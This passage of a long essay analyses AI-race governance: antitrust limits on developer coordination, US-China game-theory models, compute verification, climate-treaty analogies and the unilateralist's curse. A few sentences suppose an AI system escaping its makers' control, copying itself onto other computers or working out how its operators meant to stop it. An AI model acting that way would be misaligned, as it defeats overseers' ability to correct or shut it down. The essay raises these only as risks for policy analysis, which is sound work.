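If legislators will not set a limit, developers could try to agree on one themselves. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing simply to produce less, and courts usually refuse to consider justifications for such agreements. Courts are more lenient towards shared technical standards, whose benefits they weigh against the harm to competition. Developers would therefore face a fairly low legal risk if they agreed to run the same safety tests and each decided for itself whether to release its model. Agreeing to cap everyone's training runs would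 be riskier because it is much closer to a cartel's agreement to restrict output.

Competitors who agree to slow a technology can break antitrust law even if they don't fix prices. In 1969 American carmakers settled a Justice Department lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay anti-pollution devices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that would have protected the public, AI developers would be holding back technology that might endanger it. But the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' safety argument in 1978, so developers can't count on a court to treat their agreement differently.

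Companies can avoid this antitrust problem in several ways. The simplest is a statute, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired. They may also lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not forbid companies from jointly petitioning the government. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, although customers and competitors could still sue for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also pass an exemption specifically for AI safety. It ought to be narrow, because companies allowed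 to discuss how fast to develop their models could easily go on to discuss prices.

Critics of Amodei's call for a slowdown said in 2026 that slowing down would protect the companies already in the lead. That depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader has a capability of 10, a follower has 6, and each gains 2 a year. A rule that halves everyone's rate of progress preserves the gap of 4. A ceiling that starts at 10 and rises by 1 a year holds back only the leader, and the follower catches up in four years. A ceiling would therefore address much of the criticism, but it would also bring a second developer to the most dangerous level permitted. It might still benefit the leaders financially, because they would all spend less trying to outdo one another.

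### The race between two countries

No court can fine the United States or China, so an agreement between them lasts only while each prefers to keep it. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model when both would prefer to. In their model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting precautions. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B* for adopting it later. Each has an even chance of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

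By accelerating alone, a country raises its expected prize by

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in an assurance game. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so that accelerating alone is worth 12. The table uses these invented numbers to show what one country gets.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
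| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 72 | 62 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 48 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 50 |

When the cost *c* is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When it is 20, a country keeps to the baseline if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than 60 per cent (12 divided by 20). But it still accelerates if it expects its rival to, because *c* is the same in the model whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. If a second racer added more than 12 to the cost, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

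In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for, such as that it would give a decisive military advantage, also imply that the race is likely to end in war or loss of control. A state that puts survival first should then prefer to cooperate.

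That conclusion requires both governments to believe in the danger. If one puts *c* at 10 and the other at 20, the first accelerates, and the second, expecting this, accelerates too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions, and fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. If the countries are in an assurance game, this fear is reasonable, because a mistaken belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race.

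Countries may also have to decide whether to sabotage their rivals, not only whether to accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a one-shot game in which two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give both the most economic growth.

### How long cheating could go unnoticed

An agreement is easier to keep when countries choose repeatedly. In another version of the Abraham and colleagues model, the countries choose every round until AGI arrives, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Suppose *c* is 10, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and both paces are equally profitable in the meantime. A country that cheats gains its advantage of 12 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If the rival responds after one round, the advantage is worth 1.2 on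 average, while the race that follows leaves the cheat 10 worse off. The agreement therefore holds, even though the same numbers produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once.

If the rival takes longer to notice, cheating pays better. Extending the calculation to longer delays gives these limits.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Rounds of undetected cheating the agreement can survive |
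|---|---|
| 10% | 17 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |

An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant, and inspections have to become faster as it gets closer. The limits in the table are also too generous, because the model puts the two countries back on equal terms as soon as the cheating is discovered. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a firm that cheats keeps its lead. If a hidden lead could become decisive, retaliation would come too late, and the threat of it would not deter cheating. Even a country that wanted to keep the agreement might then cheat for fear that the other already had.

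### What inspectors could count

An AI treaty may be easier to police than Shulman and Armstrong expected in 2011, because training frontier models now takes so many chips that the largest projects are hard to hide. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw about 40 megawatts. Inspectors could look for the building, its power supply and its cooling equipment. They could also count chips as they leave the factory, since Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced ones.

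Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. A data centre that serves customers one month could train a new model the next, so inspectors would need records of large training runs and some way of checking them. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

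Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that states may not accept the monitoring a moratorium would need. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds every year, the run that took 29,000 chips would take about 360 four years later, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. A limit on computing power would have to keep falling to prevent anyone from building the same model, and eventually it would be too low to enforce. Verification of this kind can probably support an agreement for some years, but not permanently.

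### Trading technology for restraint

A country that is behind may refuse a limit that would keep it behind for good. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the treaty and partly to other causes, such as the protection of nuclear-armed allies. They also note that some critics blame the civilian help for spreading weapons technology.

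Simply paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard is too far behind to compete, so the laggard, foreseeing this, rejects the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the bargain.

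When being first is very valuable, the bargain works only if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader, but not so close that it would rather take its chances in the race. The bargain does not require perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader usually has to give up selling products based on a discovery to keep it hidden, so hiding it is expensive. This argument is less reassuring for AI than for most technologies, because a developer can benefit from an unreleased model by using it to build the next one.

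The US government has been moving in the opposite direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, AsiaOne reports. Sharing only safety methods would be easier to defend at home. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. However, a rival would not have to give anything in return for these methods, and might develop AI faster if it felt safer.

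### The American-Chinese talks

In September 2026 the United States and China discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

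After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement covers how armies use AI and doesn't limit how fast companies develop it.

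The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. As of early December, neither government appears to have proposed a limit on AI development to the other, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

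The incident channel may still be useful. In the RAND model, cooperation becomes possible when both governments believe the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and each knows the other believes it. Honest reports of accidents could bring their estimates of the danger closer together. But a government that reports an accident also reveals something about what its developers can do, so each will be tempted to report as little as possible.

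## The comparison with climate change

Governments have been negotiating over climate change for more than 30 years, so people who want international rules for AI often look to those negotiations for lessons. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, a post on an AI safety forum, uses pollution to explain the externality. A city government can usually deal with pollution inside its borders, but global pollution requires countries to cooperate.

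Others have used the comparison to argue for acting early. In May 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the threat from AI might be "more urgent" than climate change. To people who thought it was too early to worry about superhuman AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied by asking whether it was also "too soon" to act on climate disasters expected later this century. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites both when discussing whether international law obliges states to take precautions.

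Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has used the comparison to urge international agreement on AI and to explain why it is difficult. OODA Loop quotes him as saying in 2023 that the world took "too long to coordinate an effective global response" to climate change and could not afford the same delay with AI. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that AI rules work only when most nations agree to them and that such agreement seemed very hard to achieve, adding, "Just look at climate."

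Some climate experts resent competing with AI for attention. In The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), the journalist Chico Harlan quotes the environmental policy professor Leah Stokes, who says that climate change is already killing people while the threat from AI is hypothetical. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks AI is more likely to end humanity than climate change is. Both could be right, since Stokes is talking about present deaths and Ord about extinction.

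### A scientific panel for AI

The institution that AI writers most often want to copy is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research for governments. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued that lawmakers did not understand AI well enough to regulate it. The IPCC does no research of its own, and they thought an AI panel that also stayed out of research and policy would avoid conflicts of interest. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), including Amodei, set out a fuller plan in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, which called for independent funding and protection for companies' secrets.

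The United Nations now has a panel of 40 experts on AI. In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The panel also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. The IPCC publishes assessments roughly every six years, long enough for 10 to 18 such doublings, so an AI panel has to report much more often.

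It also has less to review. Trager (2024), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expected a similar commission to struggle because there was so little research on advanced AI. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the IPCC's use of several independent models but noted that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that wanted conservative estimates. AI companies have similar reasons to want the risks of their systems understated.

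A harsher objection is that panels change very little. Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate* points out that global emissions have risen by more than half since the IPCC's first report in 1990, and concludes that the UN's AI panel is almost certainly useless. This goes too far, because emissions might have risen even more without the IPCC. Harlan reports that scientists once projected about 4°C of warming and now project 2.6°C under current policies, though nobody knows how much the IPCC contributed to the improvement. A trusted panel could also help countries in an assurance game by convincing each that the others see the danger.

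### Where AI is easier and where it is harder

| Feature | Climate change | AI catastrophe | AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Billions of people burn fuel | A few companies train frontier models | Easier |
| Unit of measurement | A tonne of carbon dioxide | None that tracks the danger | Harder |
| Onset of harm | Mostly gradual | Possibly sudden | Harder |
| Evidence of cause | Settled science | Few precedents | Harder |
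| Who gains from restraint | Not the fossil fuel companies | Perhaps the developers, if all slow down | Easier |
| Prize for being first | Small | Possibly enormous | Harder |
| Reversing mistakes | Slow and partial | Impossible after extinction | Harder |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts AI as harder on the first feature too, because it involves more diverse actors than climate change. That may be true of the people who use AI, but very few companies can train a frontier model, and they depend on equally few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML has sold commercially. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some states may form a "privileged group", meaning they would gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others did. The United States, for example, might find it worthwhile to pay for AI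 safety research even if no other country did. But AI safety can depend on the least careful developer, whereas a climate agreement can still work if a few small countries ignore it.

Gradual harm gives governments time to learn, but it also lets them put off acting. AI might also cause harm gradually. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) told Harlan that society could automate one process after another until everything was automated, and then something could go wrong.

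Weil expects ordinary AI accidents to be easier to trace than the harm from greenhouse gases, so the conclusion about evidence applies only to catastrophes. But climate scientists agree on what causes warming and how to reduce it, and solar panels and electric cars already work. No one has a proven method for controlling an AI system much more capable than its makers.

AI companies have been more willing than oil companies to discuss restraint. When their leaders backed a slowdown in September 2026, the climate campaigner McKibben (2026) wrote in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* that this had "never happened in the forty years of the climate fight". Any effective climate policy reduces an oil company's sales, but an AI company that slows down along with its rivals can keep its customers and face less danger. This difference may not last. GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence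 from Other Global Risks* says that efforts to reduce a global risk often depend on support from people who stand to lose by them. It gives the fossil fuel industry's attempts to play down global warming as one path AI companies could follow.

The most important difference is probably that AI offers a prize for being first. A country that burns more coal than its neighbour may get cheaper power, but it doesn't shut the neighbour out of anything. Competition can even help the climate, because companies racing to make cheaper solar panels help to cut emissions, whereas AI developers are racing to build the technology that creates the danger.

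Climate mistakes are also hard to undo, because much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but people can still adapt and cut emissions later. A developer can quickly withdraw a faulty AI model unless it has published the weights. After extinction, however, there would be "no chance to learn from failure and try again", as Leigh said in his Australian Treasury lecture.

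### Why a carbon price does not transfer

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it. A government can therefore charge every emitter the same price per tonne, or let companies trade permits. If a steelworks pays a power station to cut a tonne instead, the climate is no worse off.

Computing power does not work this way. Suppose two developers each have a permit for one training run of the same size. The careful developer's run has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless one's has a 1 in 10,000 chance. (These numbers are invented.) If the careful developer sells its permit and the careless one uses it for a second run, total computing stays the same, but the risk nearly doubles to about 1 in 5,000.

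A regulator could prevent this by banning trade or by charging each developer according to its precautions. Either way, it would have to inspect each developer, and the scheme would be closer to licensing than to a carbon price. A carbon price also works by discouraging many small additions to the harm, whereas a single training run might cause the whole catastrophe. As with other harms that rise steeply, a cap may suit AI risk better than a price.

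### What Montreal had and Kyoto lacked

Climate treaties have had mixed results. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for rich countries only. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising. An earlier treaty on a different atmospheric problem, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, succeeded. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

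In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett attributed much of the difference to incentives. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. The more countries joined, the more an outsider lost, so once enough had joined, the others had a reason to follow. Richer members also helped poorer ones with the cost. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make a larger cut in the next period, but it could escape the penalty by refusing to take part in it.

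Giving up CFCs was also far cheaper than giving up fossil fuels. The American government estimated that the benefits to the United States would greatly exceed the costs even if no other country acted.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to clear scientific consensus and the availability of alternative technologies. Some of that consensus came after governments signed the protocol, when scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. This is encouraging for AI, where governments may also have to act on incomplete evidence. The lack of an alternative is a bigger obstacle. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but no AI company can yet offer a substitute for frontier AI that is just as useful and known to be safe.

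### What a club would require

William Nordhaus proposed using trade in a similar way to cut emissions in his 2015 article *Climate Clubs*. Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. He found that a large club would not last without a penalty, because outsiders would benefit from its emission cuts without sharing the cost. With a tariff of a few per cent, a large club could last if the agreed carbon price was moderate.

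Suppose a club's rules cost a country $10 billion a year, and it exports $400 billion a year to members. If a 3 per cent tariff costs it 3 per cent of those exports, it loses $12 billion by staying out, so it joins. If the club is small and buys only $100 billion of its exports, it loses $3 billion and stays out. (These numbers are invented too.)

An AI club would therefore need enough important members at the start, a safety rule whose compliance they could check, and a penalty greater than the gain from racing. A tariff that cost a country $12 billion would do little to deter it if it expected to gain $500 billion by being first. Refusing to sell it advanced chips would be more effective, because that would also slow it down. But the refusal would give the country a reason to join only if members promised to sell it chips once it accepted the rules. The United States restricts China's access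 to advanced chips but does not appear to have made such an offer.

A club also has to keep its largest members. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an international agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States from it. The article also describes a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for common AI safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency. Those countries could start a club, but without the United States it would leave out most frontier developers.

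### Weitzman and the worst outcomes

The part of climate economics that may transfer best to AI deals with unlikely but extremely bad outcomes, which Martin Weitzman analysed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Weitzman's lecture slides, *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), use two estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled to illustrate the problem. Both put the chance of at least 3°C at 50 per cent and the chance of at least 4.5°C at 15 per cent. They differ mainly on extreme warming. One has a thin tail, meaning the chance falls very fast as the warming gets more extreme, and puts the chance of at least 10°C below one in a million. The other has a fat tail and puts that chance at 1.4 per cent, about 20,000 times higher. Extreme outcomes are rare, so there is little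 data to show which estimate is right.

With the fat tail, the chance of reaching a given temperature falls to about an eighth each time the temperature doubles. If the damage grew, say, tenfold with each doubling, each doubling would add more to the expected damage than the one before, and the total would grow without limit. Weitzman proved a more general result, the dismal theorem, in which people's losses grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero. He also argued that learning does not remove the fat tail, because scientists must estimate how variable the climate is from limited data. With such a tail, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis depends mostly on how the analyst treats the worst outcomes.

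The main criticism, made by Nordhaus among others, is that the theorem assumes people would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, when in practice they accept small risks of death every day. If there is a limit to how bad the worst outcome can be, the expected loss is finite and cost-benefit analysis works again. But any limit an analyst chooses is a guess, and the answer may depend heavily on it. Without a limit, any remote danger with a fat enough tail could justify spending everything, and the theorem gives no way to choose among such dangers. Weitzman himself called applying the theorem "exceedingly tricky" in the abstract of *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change* (2009).

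Posner's finite price for human extinction is one such guess. Most of the expected harm from AI may still come from the less likely outcomes, as in the tax example.

Unlike carbon emissions, AI could also turn out extremely well, and a slowdown would delay those gains. In a paper that predates the one on safety spending, Jones found that the acceptable risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. If every doubling of consumption makes people equally better off, large enough gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make them, they should accept far less risk, even if AI made consumption infinite. A fat tail of bad outcomes alone therefore doesn't show that AI development should slow down.

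### Nuclear weapons and pandemics

Some people who warn about AI compare it with risks other than climate change. In May 2023 Hassabis signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons (Milmo, *Hope or horror?*, 2023). *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) also uses nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents.

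Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for the military advantage that states might seek from AI. GCRI suggests that the first race to build an atomic bomb shows what a race to build AI could be like. Rival states have also complied with some nuclear agreements that inspectors could check. But governments control nuclear weapons and don't sell them to the public, so they are a weaker comparison for commercial pressure. A bomb also can't act on its own or escape its makers' control, as an AI system might.

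An accident at one laboratory can start a pandemic that affects everyone, and an AI model that copied itself onto other computers might spread harm in a similar way. Leigh points out that many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020, despite the warning from earlier outbreaks of SARS, Ebola and other diseases. The 1975 Asilomar conference is a more hopeful precedent from biology. Scientists there agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, though they had much less money at stake than AI companies do. Unlike a virus, a capable AI system could also plan, and it might work out how its operators meant to stop it.

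## What the economic framing leaves out

A company may release a dangerous model because it ignores other people's losses, or because it underestimates the danger even if it cares about those losses. Taxes and damages give a company a reason to care, so they may do little to prevent an honest mistake.

### Five careful groups and one mistake

Suppose five groups have each built the same dangerous model, and none would release it if they knew it was dangerous. Each group tests the model independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one group releases it. With ten groups, that chance would be 65 per cent.

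Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* groups has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

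In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, typically of about 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action is good, and the chance that at least one of five people takes it is 58 per cent. If the true value is −2, those figures fall to 2 and 11 per cent. The curse is therefore much weaker for plainly terrible ideas. But an AI model that could cause a catastrophe may look much like one that couldn't, so developers' errors could be large compared with the difference they are trying to detect.

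This happens even though everyone in the model wants what is best for everyone and nobody is biased towards acting. In the earlier example, an early release brought $500 billion of benefits and risked a $100 trillion disaster. Suppose the law gave the developer perfect incentives by making it pay for all the harm and rewarding it for all the benefit. If the release really adds a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the expected loss is $2 trillion and the developer should wait. But if the developer thinks the added risk is 0.1 per cent, it expects a loss of only $100 billion and goes ahead.

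A tax or an insurance premium could still stop a developer that underestimates the risk, but only if an official or an insurer had estimated it better. That would override the developer's judgment rather than correct its motives.

The best defence of the economic framing is that incentives affect how hard people look for danger. A developer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to buy better tests. If those tests halved each group's chance of error to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one release would fall from 41 to 23 per cent. This incentive is weaker for disasters too large for any company to pay for, and nobody may yet know how to build a test that would reveal the danger.

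The 41 per cent figure also holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests. If all five were always wrong on the same occasions, the chance of a release would be only 10 per cent, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. The groups could share their evidence, require a stronger case before acting alone, or vote. In the example, a majority of the five would wrongly judge the model safe less than 1 per cent of the time, although a vote would help much less if they shared a blind spot. Companies that voted on one another's releases might also be accused of running a cartel. Requiring unanimous consent would make it too easy to block a safe model. If each group had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly fearing such a model, there would be a 41 per cent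 chance that at least one of them blocked it.

The online post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to agents who know they are fallible and allow for it. That is true in principle. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four people able to act should do so only if they estimate the value of acting to be above 1, not just above 0. But a developer would need to know roughly how many others faced the same choice, and it would have to hold back while less reflective rivals went ahead.

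Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points to the historical record. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A stronger reply for catastrophic risks is that the historical record contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

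One actor can also do a lot of good alone. Rendall and colleagues point out that if a single state learned how to control advanced AI and shared the method, other states would probably adopt it.

### Does talk of a race start one?

In an assurance game, a country that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race. People who describe AI development as a race may therefore help to cause one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, and look for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration.

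American officials have embraced the story of an AI race. Lawfare quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China specialist Samm Sacks describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

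The strongest case for racing takes safety into account. In a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that the free world's survival was therefore at stake. According to Rendall and colleagues, he also thought that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it for alignment work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The 2013 race model supports part of this, since the leader in that model has more room for precautions when its lead is larger.

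Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China accepts American terms, or loses power without unacceptable harm, and does not first start a war to prevent the American lead. The plan also requires an American government willing to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. The lab leaders' language may add to the danger of war. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that if China takes the threat of Western domination seriously, it might act first.

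The law professor Gilad Abiri opposes the deregulation that the race story supports. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but it never became law. Abiri denies that a lead would last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Abiri also denies that fewer rules reliably speed up innovation or that faster innovation makes a country safer.

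If leads are that short, a country gains little by giving up its safety rules, but a supporter of racing could answer that the country also has no time to spare. Abiri adds that the belief survives because it suits technology companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. That may be true, but the rivalry could still be real.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions whether developing AI quickly makes sense even for a selfish country or company. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people who feared a machine capable of destroying humanity could try to stop anyone from building it, instead of building a safer one first. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an essay for Time, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints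 because someone more careless might.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two people are on the ice. The first across gets 100, the second gets 60, and both get nothing if the ice breaks. If both walk, the ice holds and each gets 80 on average. If one sprints, the ice has a 30 per cent chance of breaking, so the sprinter gets 70 on average and the walker 42. If both sprint and the chance doubles to 60 per cent, each gets 32 on average, so walking is the better choice whatever Bob does. But if a second sprinter raises the chance only from 30 to 35 per cent, two sprinters get 52 each, and somebody who expects Bob to sprint should sprint too. Whether Grace is right therefore depends on how much danger a second sprinter adds.

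Companies and governments are behaving like racers, but this does not show that they understand what they could win. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing their hardest at chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma between two countries and change two of its payoffs.

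| What happens | A country's payoff in the original dilemma | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the payoff when both countries race because a race increases several dangers that alignment alone would not remove. For instance, one country might attack the other to stop it from winning, or AI might help one side find the other's nuclear submarines and so make a first strike tempting. They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A rival only slightly behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre running it.

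Even after these changes, a country never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The argument therefore also relies on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean their numbers only as rankings, but taking them literally suggests how large this effect would have to be. If a rival has a 90 per cent chance of racing when the country races, holding back is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance below 60 per cent. With the original payoffs, the chance would have to fall below 27 per cent.

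According to the post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, supporters of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought the two countries were not yet racing, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on exporting advanced chips, which suggests that it has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

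These signs concern governments. Companies are plainly rivals, and avoiding the word "race" would not end their rivalry. The case that talk of a race changes how the two governments behave rests mostly on argument, so the effect is hard to estimate. But officials can check what a rival is doing before they assume the worst, and checking costs far less than an unnecessary race.

### One measure of safety and one victim

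The race models assign each developer a single level of safety and treat a disaster as a single loss. Jones's model of safety spending treats the public as one representative person. These simplifications make the calculations possible, but scholars of AI ethics argue that they hide who gets hurt, who decides what counts as harm, and who profits.

AI is already harming some people. New America's *Don't Believe Every AI You See* says that the data and models behind systems that predict loan repayment reflect particular people and power structures, not objective reality. A bank's AI system could be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still wrongly turn down the same kinds of applicant every day. A single safety score would not distinguish it from a system that treated everyone fairly. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* describes similar concerns at a 2017 conference,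 where Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, urged AI researchers to look for the harm their own work might do.

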